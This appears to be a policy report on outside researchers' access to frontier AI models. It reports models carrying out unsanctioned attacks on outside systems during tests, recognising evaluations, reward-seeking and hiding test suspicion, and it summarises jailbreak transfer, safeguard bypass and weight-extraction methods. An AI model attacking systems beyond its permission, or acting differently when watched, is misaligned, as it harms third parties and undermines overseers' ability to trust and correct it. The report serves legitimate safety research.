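Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the investigators couldn't tell whether the model hadn't considered harm or had considered it without writing anything down.

The larger gap was in information about training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training process favoured models that reach false conclusions when doing so helps complete a task. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect, because they lacked the training information and experimental data needed for a confident explanation. They also couldn't establish why Mythos 5 answered direct questions well but behaved badly in long tasks. They suggest that its alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they would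 have needed details of that training to test this.

A researcher with those details could look for training tasks that rewarded the model for exceeding its instructions. With checkpoints, the researcher could also measure whether invalid justifications became more common during training. Only Anthropic could realistically confirm the cause by repeating part of the training with different rewards.

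The lack of training information doesn't show that Anthropic refused to provide it. The investigators describe close cooperation, with both sides sharing and discussing their findings. They may not have asked for the information, or there may have been too much to assess in the 87 days between the discovery of the incident and the report. They recommend that researchers with access to detailed information about training investigate the question further.

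Because of the same gap, AISI could not settle whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. In only 2% of its runs did Mythos 5 consider that it might be in an alignment evaluation, while more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Anthropic is far better placed than AISI to check that explanation, since it knows what it changed between the models.

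Recognition of the simulation caused even more trouble with GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran before the model's public release, with its cyber classifiers off. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessors. But in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. The investigators therefore left it out of their main analysis of the incident.

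AISI had early access to GPT-6 Astra and its full reasoning but still couldn't say how the model would behave on the real internet. AISI is working on a more realistic simulation, which might help where more runs of the same test would not. Steering might also help, but OpenAI would have to let AISI change the model's activations.

AISI continued its pre-release testing with work on how easily monitors can follow what models do, which AISI published in December.

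### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, has received a different kind of access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. METR found that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

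Data on how quickly a company's models improve is outside-the-box access, and none of AISI's projects described here included anything like it. But such data would not have explained why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. A researcher would have needed information about that model's training to explain the attack.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had seen this evidence, but outside readers cannot, so they can't fully check the estimate. METR could still criticise the company, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

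AISI knew less about Anthropic than METR did, but it could publish more of the evidence it used. Its report on Mythos 5 includes the experimental methods, the number of runs, the categories of invalid reasoning and many excerpts from the model's chain of thought. AISI replaced details that might identify people or systems with placeholders. Another researcher can, for instance, disagree with how AISI classified a justification and explain why. This is a considerable advantage for alignment research, which depends on others being able to examine and repeat results.

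METR has also gained access to records of incidents. In four earlier cases, Claude models broke into outside systems during tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. In its assessment of those cases, Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with it. By comparison, AISI had less than one week to test Sonnet 4.5. Permission to talk to staff also matters, because METR can't learn from a transcript why a company chose a particular training task or dismissed an early warning.

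Even so, an outside investigator sees much less than the company. Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents and had Claude review all 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. AISI can search its own evaluations in the same way, but it has no comparable view of how a developer's models behave outside them. AISI has agreed to share the Mythos 5 transcripts with METR so that METR can review AISI's conduct as well as the model's.

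### Do outsiders ever see inside a closed model?

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outsiders rarely if ever see a model's internals or training data. The published record supports this claim for government institutes and closed frontier models. AISI had the weights of the models in its sandbagging game, but those were versions of an open-weight model. The researchers in the data-poisoning study controlled the training data of models they had made themselves. In the Mythos 5 investigation, AISI lacked information about training, which would have been especially valuable there.

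The claim is less accurate for private research partners, at least since the summer of 2026. In the o3 study, OpenAI gave Apollo Research deeper access than any institute has reported receiving for a closed model. OpenAI did most of the training itself, so Apollo didn't need to hold the weights.

That study also shows that a developer can give outsiders useful access to a model's training history without publishing everything. The developer probably agreed more readily because o3 was an old model by then, so its checkpoints had less commercial value than a current model's. Institutes could make good use of old checkpoints to study how misaligned aims arise, but could not rely on them for advice on an upcoming release.

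AISI's published work includes no similar project, and the reason is unclear. Developers may have refused, or AISI may have spent its limited time with developers on pre-release tests, which governments need urgently. AISI may also have access that it can't disclose. These explanations would call for different remedies.

The table lists the main projects. A dash means that the published summary gives no period of access.

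| Project | Model | Depth | Time allowed | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint British and American test, November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pre-release access | – | Joint evaluation |
| Joint British and American test, December 2024 | o1 | Pre-release access | – | Joint evaluation |
| AISI's work on safeguards, September 2025 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Non-public tools and details of safeguards | Ongoing | Account of the collaborations |
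| Data-poisoning study, October 2025 | Models trained for the study | Control of the training data | – | Joint paper |
| AISI's alignment tests, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5 | Behavioural tests, before release for Opus 4.5 | Under a week for Sonnet 4.5 | Alignment evaluation |
| AISI's sabotage study, April 2026 | Recent frontier models | Behavioural tests | – | Study and updated test method |
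| AISI's test of unsanctioned attacks, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release access, full chain of thought, cyber classifiers off | – | Paper |
| AISI's incident investigation, October 2026 | Mythos 5, compared with other models | Full chain of thought, unredacted transcripts, cyber classifiers off; no detailed training information | 87 days from discovery to report | Technical report with excerpts |
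| METR's assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic's models | Internal company data | – | Report with most of the key evidence redacted |
| AISI's monitoring tests, December 2026 | Several models, including Mythos 5.2 | Pre-release access | – | Technical report |

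## Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

No institute has reported reading the activations of a closed frontier model. Anyone with enough computing power can read an open-weight model's activations, steer the model or fine-tune it without asking the developer. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Researchers can therefore use them in place of closed models for much of the work of inventing and checking methods, but not to find out why a particular closed model behaves as it does.

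### What the institutes gain from having the weights

An institute that has downloaded a model has full white-box access to it, and the developer can't revoke that access. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, but the request did not affect models AISI had already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also points out that a provider can't change or retire an open-weight model that people are using. Researchers can therefore return to the same version years later, for instance to compare it with its successors.

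AISI's Model Transparency team, which studies whether models could undermine safety tests, needs access to model weights for some of its work. In 2026 it repeated an Anthropic experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested. The team used GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Steering with concepts unrelated to testing can also change a model's behaviour, which makes such results harder to interpret. According to gentic.news, the team concluded that Anthropic had probably found behaviour that really depended on recognising the test, but that people should be cautious about safety claims based on steering.

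Even without access to Claude's activations, the team could find a weakness in a method that a closed developer relies on, and the developer can now add better controls.

Researchers who study open-weight models can also publish their code, data and checkpoints. Black and two colleagues at AISI did this when they followed up another Anthropic study, which had found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can become misaligned in other ways. Anyone who doubts their result can rerun the training or examine the same checkpoints, but would need the developer's permission to look inside a closed model that AISI had studied.

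AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Researchers removed harmful material from a model's training data before training it, then tried to put the dangerous knowledge back by fine-tuning. Filtering the data was over ten times as effective at resisting this fine-tuning as defences added after training, and it didn't significantly reduce the model's general performance.

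The American centre has also worked on downloadable models, mostly to measure what Chinese ones can do. In November 2025, under its earlier name, CAISI, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it has since tested models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. It could use the same files for alignment research without any developer's permission, so its mandate and budget limit that research more than access does.

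These advantages begin only once the weights are public. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot launched it but before the weights were released. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

### How far behind are the open models?

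AISI gave open and closed models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. It regards the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

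Other estimates vary with the tasks and the method. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of it limited to cyber tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a public closed model first reached the same score on another general index.

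| Measured by | Tasks | Open-weight model | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| CAISI | Several fields | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
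| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | 6 |

The measured lag depends on the date of the comparison, since it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An institute that wants to know about unreleased models may therefore be further behind than the table shows.

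The choice of benchmark matters even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and some of the test's questions may end up in the training data.

When Amazon released Ergo, it published results that show the same pattern (Amazon, 2026). On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%. On the longest of Amazon's private tasks, Kimi scored 13.1% and Ergo 20.5%, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. Amazon has a commercial reason to make Ergo look good against Kimi, but none to exaggerate how far both are behind Claude.

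An open model that loses track of long tasks is less useful for alignment research, because some of the most worrying behaviour occurs in those tasks. Mythos 5, for example, answered direct questions about its attack sensibly and then continued the attack. An open model that loses track will rarely get far enough for researchers to see what it would have done.

A model can also lack some abilities altogether, which an average lag doesn't show. When the two institutes asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

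All of these figures measure what models can do and give little evidence of what they are inclined to do. AISI warns against extending its results even to other capabilities. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, but the model refused none of the hazardous tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Models from a single company can differ just as much, as Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did in AISI's simulated hacking challenges.

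A capability gap helps show which problems an institute could study on an open model. For example, a model has to be able to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. By Raschka's measure, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. There is therefore little reason to expect that an open model lacks the general ability to show the problems closed models had that month. Whether it does show them depends on how its developer trained it.

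### What does it cost to run and retrain one?

Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). For a model with a round trillion, stored at one byte each, the memory needed is

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 1 TB.

A server with eight 141 GB processors has 1.128 TB, so the model just fits and leaves 128 GB for activations and the text it is processing. Ergo would leave about 28 GB, enough for short inputs but not much else. Moonshot AI lists 2.8 trillion weights for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which at one byte each would need at least 20 processors, or three servers. Models of this size typically use only a small share of their weights for each token, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

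An institute that only wants to query an open model can pay a hosting company to run it, but for white-box work it generally has to run the model itself. At the hosting prices AISI used, a simulated network attack of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the two Claude models.

Full fine-tuning takes far more memory, because the program stores several numbers for each weight. A common arrangement uses two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that help to set the size of each step:

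2 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 bytes per weight.

A trillion weights then need 16 TB. At 141 GB per processor, the institute needs at least 114 processors, or 15 servers, before it stores any activations. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the minimum is 318 processors.

LoRA avoids most of this, because the program needs gradients, precise copies and running averages only for the small correction it trains. Suppose the correction has 1.6% as many numbers as the model, or 16 billion. At 16 bytes each, these numbers take 256 GB and bring the total to about 1.26 TB. Nine processors can hold that, though activations will take up more memory.

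The saving is just as large when a project needs many variants. The o3 study used 144 fine-tuned models. Storing 144 full copies of a trillion-weight model would take 144 TB, while 144 LoRA corrections at two bytes per number would take less than 5 TB. The institute can keep one copy of the model in memory and swap the corrections in and out.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of time as well as memory, because the model has to write many answers before each update, and on long tasks each answer can take hours. An institute can therefore fine-tune a trillion-weight model on a few thousand documents much more easily than it can repeat the kind of training in which reward-seeking seems to arise.

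Britain has the public hardware for this work. Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 processors with 96 GB of fast memory each, so full fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model would use about 3% of them. AISI's published engineering guide for other evaluators covers hosting and studying the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. The EU's JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about four times as many processors of the same type, and the AI Office would need a small share of them.

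The American centre can afford less. Its budget is $10 million a year, and renting 15 servers costs about $260,000 a month, assuming a price of $3 per processor per hour. It could pay for a few large experiments but hardly for a programme of them, unless another agency gave it time on a government computer.

Renting hardware also brings back some of the dependence that open weights are supposed to remove. A foreign cloud company, or its government, could cut off an institute's access to the servers that run its downloaded models. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

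### Which findings carry over to closed models?

Researchers have tested whether open-weight models can stand in for closed ones when developing attacks on safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients from Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, to find strings of characters that made it comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although nobody outside OpenAI could compute gradients for those models. They worked for only about 2% of requests on Anthropic's Claude 2. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the attack worked so much better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's.

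Methods have carried over fairly well between open-weight and closed models. Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking, largely developed on open-weight models, gave informative results on o3. Steering against test awareness affected both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model that Hua and colleagues trained. Filtering training data also seems to help beyond the models in AISI's study, since Anthropic reported that it reduced harmful capabilities and preserved useful ones. Developers disclose little about how they filter data for their commercial models, so outsiders can't tell how well filtering works there.

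Findings about how strong a tendency is, or whether a model has it at all, have carried over less well between models. OpenAI's o3 showed a growing preference for the grader, but the first attempt to find the same trend in Olmo 3 failed. Redwood Research's two cheating models, both open-weight, favoured the grader to very different degrees. If results vary this much between two open models, neither gives a reliable estimate of how strong the tendency is in a closed one.

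There is little evidence for or against using open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones. Most comparisons involve one or two models on each side, and researchers rarely run the same white-box experiment on an open and a closed model of similar ability. An institute can compare behaviour itself by giving the closed model and several open models the same tests, then choosing the open model whose answers are most similar. That makes the open model a more plausible stand-in, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

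It's also hard to tell whether similarities between open and closed models arose independently. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their outputs, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. If the accusation is true, Moonshot's Kimi may have copied Claude's habit of remarking that it is being tested, without having anything like the internal process that produces those remarks in Claude. In that case, a researcher who found the same remarks in both models couldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

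### What do the weights leave out?

Someone with a model's weights can see what training produced but usually not how the training was done. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Developers of open-weight models also seldom publish the tasks and graders they used in reinforcement learning, or checkpoints saved during it. An institute that finds reward-seeking in Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore describe the behaviour in detail but only guess at its cause, much as AISI did with Mythos 5.

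Researchers can learn a little more from GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, the two share a base model and every improvement came from later training. Researchers can therefore compare the two models' internals and attribute any new trait to that training. They still can't tell which tasks or rewards were responsible, and with only two models to compare, they can't see when the trait appeared.

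Closed developers may also use kinds of training that open models haven't had. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage in areas where they could apply reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. Such training could make a model flatter users or hide its mistakes, since users can reward answers that only look good. An open model might not develop the same habits if its developer has far fewer users to learn from.

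Open-weight models also lack the safeguards around a closed product. A closed developer can filter inputs and outputs, monitor customers and ban them, but users who download a model's weights can remove any protections that come with them. An institute can use an open model to study filters in general, but not to find out whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters would stop a misaligned model from acting.

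Fully open models supply much of what is missing, at a smaller scale. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. His examples are EleutherAI's Pythia, OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the community project Marin. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

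A researcher with such a model can search the training data for the source of a behaviour, compare checkpoints, and rerun part of the training with one thing changed. The AISI and Goodfire researchers who traced evaluation awareness chose Olmo 3 for this reason, as did the researcher who ran the reward-seeking project. But the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as Ergo, so traits that need more ability or longer reinforcement learning may not appear in it.

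Governments could pay for something larger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. If every processor in Isambard-AI performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical peak, the time needed would be

5.8 × 10²⁴ / (5,448 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.7 million seconds,

or about a month of the whole machine. Britain could therefore train one fully open model of that size, if it had the staff, the data and a working recipe. It couldn't train a dozen variants to compare different rewards without giving up most of what other scientists use the machine for. Training one base model and then varying only the later stages would be a much cheaper way to study where unwanted aims come from.

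### The trouble with Chinese models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes them politically awkward, especially for the American centre. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Kratsios's accusation gives opponents of Chinese models another argument, because American research on Kimi could look like endorsing a product its critics consider stolen.

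The security objections to open-weight models have substance. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 would help build cyber exploits. AISI describes the risk from releasing the weights of such models as persistent and irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies.

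These concerns justify caution about releasing or deploying such a model, but they are poor reasons not to study it in a laboratory. A researcher can run it on machines with no internet connection, and weak safeguards hardly matter if the aim is to study what the model does without them. CAISI's evaluations show that an American agency can work with Chinese models. A future ban could still stop the centre from using them, and concern about misuse could lead developers anywhere to keep their next models closed.

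American researchers can use Ergo or gpt-oss-120b instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi by Raschka's measure, but that lag matters little for most work on methods, which doesn't need the newest model.

### One model's aims

Even if an open-weight model matched a closed one in ability and all its training data were published, the institutes could not use it to answer some of their most important questions. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes an example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason. Anthropic used a tool in which one part puts a model's activations into words and the other tries to rebuild the activations from those words, which shows how much the description has captured. The tool helped the auditors trace the Russian answers to malformed examples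 in the data Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model.

The tool also indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested more often than it said so in writing. The measured rate of suspicion was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 there was no mention of it in the output. Results just above 5% are weak evidence, because the tool gave readings of up to 4% on ordinary use. But the rate rose and fell as expected when the auditors steered the model or made the tests more realistic.

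An institute could have developed the same tool on GLM-5 and learned how often it gives false alarms. But GLM-5 was not trained on Anthropic's malformed examples, so no experiment on it could have explained the Russian answers. To find the cause, an outside investigator would have needed access to Opus 4.6's activations and training data.

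## Can developers open a model's internals without handing over the weights?

An institute could study the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 without having a copy of the model. Structured access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers, can support probes, steering and most fine-tuning. It suits open-ended interpretability research less well, and a researcher who wants to change how a model is trained still needs the developer to do much of the work.

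### Why developers refuse to share weights

Anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. A trillion weights at one byte each make a 1 TB file, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Each extra copy also makes a leak more likely. If each holder had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, sharing them with ten institutes would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to about 20%. The 2% is invented, but the risk would multiply similarly for any small figure.

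In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists this among several real cases of loss. Most of the others had nothing to do with evaluators, so refusing an institute access would not have prevented them. For example, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models, and OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models by querying them on a large scale.

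Developers also want to protect facts about a model's design, and outsiders can work some of these out from very little. A model's last layer multiplies a list of d activations, h, by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh.

However large the vocabulary is, every list of scores is a mixture of the same d columns of W, where d is the model's width. If an outsider collects 3,000 lists from a model with d = 2,048, at most 2,048 of them are linearly independent. The outsider can find d by counting the independent lists, then use further algebra to recover W, up to a change of coordinates.

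Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack on commercial models. They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The API returned only a few log-probabilities at a time, but they obtained the rest by using logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

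The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In a model with a trillion weights, a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it would hold about 3.3 billion, or 0.3% of the total. The attack is a good reason to expect internal signals to reveal some design secrets, but it is weak evidence that anyone could rebuild a frontier model from them.

Some defences against the attack would hinder research. Developers could remove logit bias, which researchers use to control what a model generates. After training, they could also add dimensions to the last layer that make the model look wider than it is but hardly affect its predictions. This would also mislead honest researchers unless the developer disclosed it.

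Another worry is that someone will misuse a version without safeguards. In 2023 criminals began using WormGPT, a chatbot whose maker said he had fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on data about malware. Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could do the same with a far more capable model. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

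So far the documented harm from evaluators has been accidental. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into a real website the previous month, during a hacking test run by the evaluation company Irregular. The models taking the test had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the problems the company found to its controls on internet access. The Mythos 5 incident at AISI also involved a model without its usual filters.

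In these accidents, models attacked outside systems from within a test environment, and the evaluators needed only black-box access to run the tests. The accidents are therefore a much stronger reason to tighten the rules for model versions without safeguards, which institutes already receive, than to withhold activations.

The last reason, staff time, gets less attention but may be the hardest to overcome. Somebody has to build the interface, vet the users, review requests and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer's staff may lack experience with such safeguards, and those who have it may be too busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so that the parties don't negotiate every arrangement from scratch. This would save time on paperwork, but hardly any on experiments like the o3 study, in which an OpenAI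 researcher did most of the training.

### Which kinds of access carry the most risk?

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. With help from 39 experts, they rated how much each kind of access to a closed model contributes to each kind of security risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table gives the ratings most relevant to alignment research, and a dash means they gave no rating. "Reconstruction" is learning enough about how a developer trained a model to build a similar one.

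| Access to | Theft of the model | Reconstruction | Tampering | Safety bypass | Harmful use | Accidental exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Internals, reading only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
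| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |

They conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and that queries and evaluation results are the least risky overall. But they rate the risk of someone getting round a model's safety training as higher with queries than with reading internals, so deeper access isn't riskier in every respect.

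The ratings for internals also combine things that a developer could separate. Reading activations and reading weights share one row, which is rated "High" for theft mainly because someone could copy the weights. An interface that returns only activations removes most of that risk. The "High" for tampering reflects the risk of backdoors and poisoned data that would affect everyone who later uses the model. A researcher who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers can't affect customers if the developer keeps that copy out of its products.

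Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They are based more on expert opinion than on incidents involving evaluators. Google supported the project, which excludes access by government regulators such as the EU AI Office. A developer could use the ratings as a checklist when designing access, but they are weak evidence of how likely any of these events is.

The paper also lists controls for each risk and who should be responsible for them. The developer would handle all the technical controls, such as secure hardware and systems that block exports, and share most of the procedural and contractual ones with the evaluator. Structured access thus reduces the developer's security risk partly by giving its staff more work.

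### Where the idea came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use AI systems at arm's length, normally through the cloud, instead of distributing the software. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while preserving safe uses. This also required developers to stop users from modifying or reverse-engineering the system, but many alignment researchers want to do work close to that.

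Researchers therefore needed a different arrangement from the one customers had. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early post from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested giving researchers special logins with deeper access. It also suggested letting them study how a model's behaviour changes over training, as DeepMind had done with its game-playing program AlphaZero.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated what access researchers need. They distinguished four kinds of access: sampling from a model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They found it largely unclear which functions of a research service would be most useful. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme, which would stop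 developers from choosing only sympathetic researchers.

### A research API for activations

The researcher sends a prompt and a list of layers and tokens. The developer's server runs the model and returns its answer with the activations at those layers and tokens. The weights and all other activations stay hidden. To steer the model, the researcher also sends a vector v and a strength α. The server then replaces the activation h with h + αv at the chosen layer and returns the changed answer.

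The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University in the US, has offered this kind of remote access to open-weight models, so the engineering is feasible. A closed developer must also decide how much to return. Kembery and colleagues warn that access to one component of a model may let users learn about another, and activations are a clear example.

Suppose a researcher can read both the input x and the output y of a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix inside the model. Since

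y = Wx,

Anyone with 4,096 independent pairs of x and y can solve for all 16.8 million weights in the matrix. At two bytes per number, those pairs take 67 MB, not much more than the 41 MB needed to fit the probe on 5,000 runs described earlier.

A cap on exports would stop a researcher from reconstructing the whole model, but not individual parts of it. Recovering a trillion weights would take at least 4 TB of exported activations, or about 11 years at 1 GB a day, but recovering a single matrix would use less than two hours of that allowance. The developer should therefore also restrict which activations a researcher can read, for instance by allowing access to only one layer in ten and never to both the input and output of the same matrix. Most probes and steering experiments would still work.

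Training a sparse autoencoder would not be practical under the same export cap, because exporting the 8 TB of activations it needs would take 22 years. Methods that trace a computation through every layer need the readings that the developer has most reason to refuse. Gradients require an additional function that runs the model backwards.

The institute also has to trust that the activations come from the model that customers use. It can send the same prompts to the public product and compare the answers, but a match doesn't prove that the activations are genuine.

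### A fine-tuning API

To fine-tune a model, the researcher sends training examples and a few settings, such as the number of steps. The developer trains a LoRA correction on its own machines and returns the name of a new model, which the researcher can query like any other. The researcher never sees the original weights, the correction or the gradients.

This is enough to test whether a model has been hiding an ability and build simple model organisms. Kembery and colleagues recommend that evaluation organisations consider developing such interfaces because they are reversible. A developer can close a fine-tuning service but can't recall weights it has released.

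The main obstacle is often the developer's rules on training data. An alignment researcher may want to train a model on examples of deception or sabotage, and an automatic filter designed to stop criminals would reject them. The institute would need an exemption, and the developer would have to isolate the resulting model and delete it afterwards.

A standard service also rewards a model only for imitating the examples. A researcher might instead want to train a model to give good answers while keeping a probe's score low, to see whether it learns to hide from the probe. With a weight λ for the second goal, the loss would be

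L = L_answers + λ · (probe score).

The developer could offer formulas like this from a fixed menu. If it let researchers submit their own code, it would have to check that the code couldn't copy weights into the results.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The institute and the developer agree on a program. The processor loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it, so both sides can check that nobody has changed it. The developer then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the institute releases the key to its encrypted test questions. The program runs the test and returns only the results both sides agreed to share.

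Unlike an ordinary API, an enclave can keep the institute's test secret from the developer, so the developer can't train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The fingerprint can also cover the weights, so the institute can check that it is testing the same model each time.

Enclaves work well for a fixed measurement, such as applying a finished probe to 10,000 runs, but poorly for exploration, because every change to the program requires a new review and a new fingerprint. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools must handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Training a trillion-weight model inside an enclave would be far more demanding than querying it.

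### Working at the developer's premises

A researcher can visit the developer, or be seconded there for longer, and run their own code on the developer's computers. They can look at one layer, notice something odd and immediately look at another, which makes on-site work the best arrangement for exploratory interpretability. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer checks the researcher's notes and results before they leave the site.

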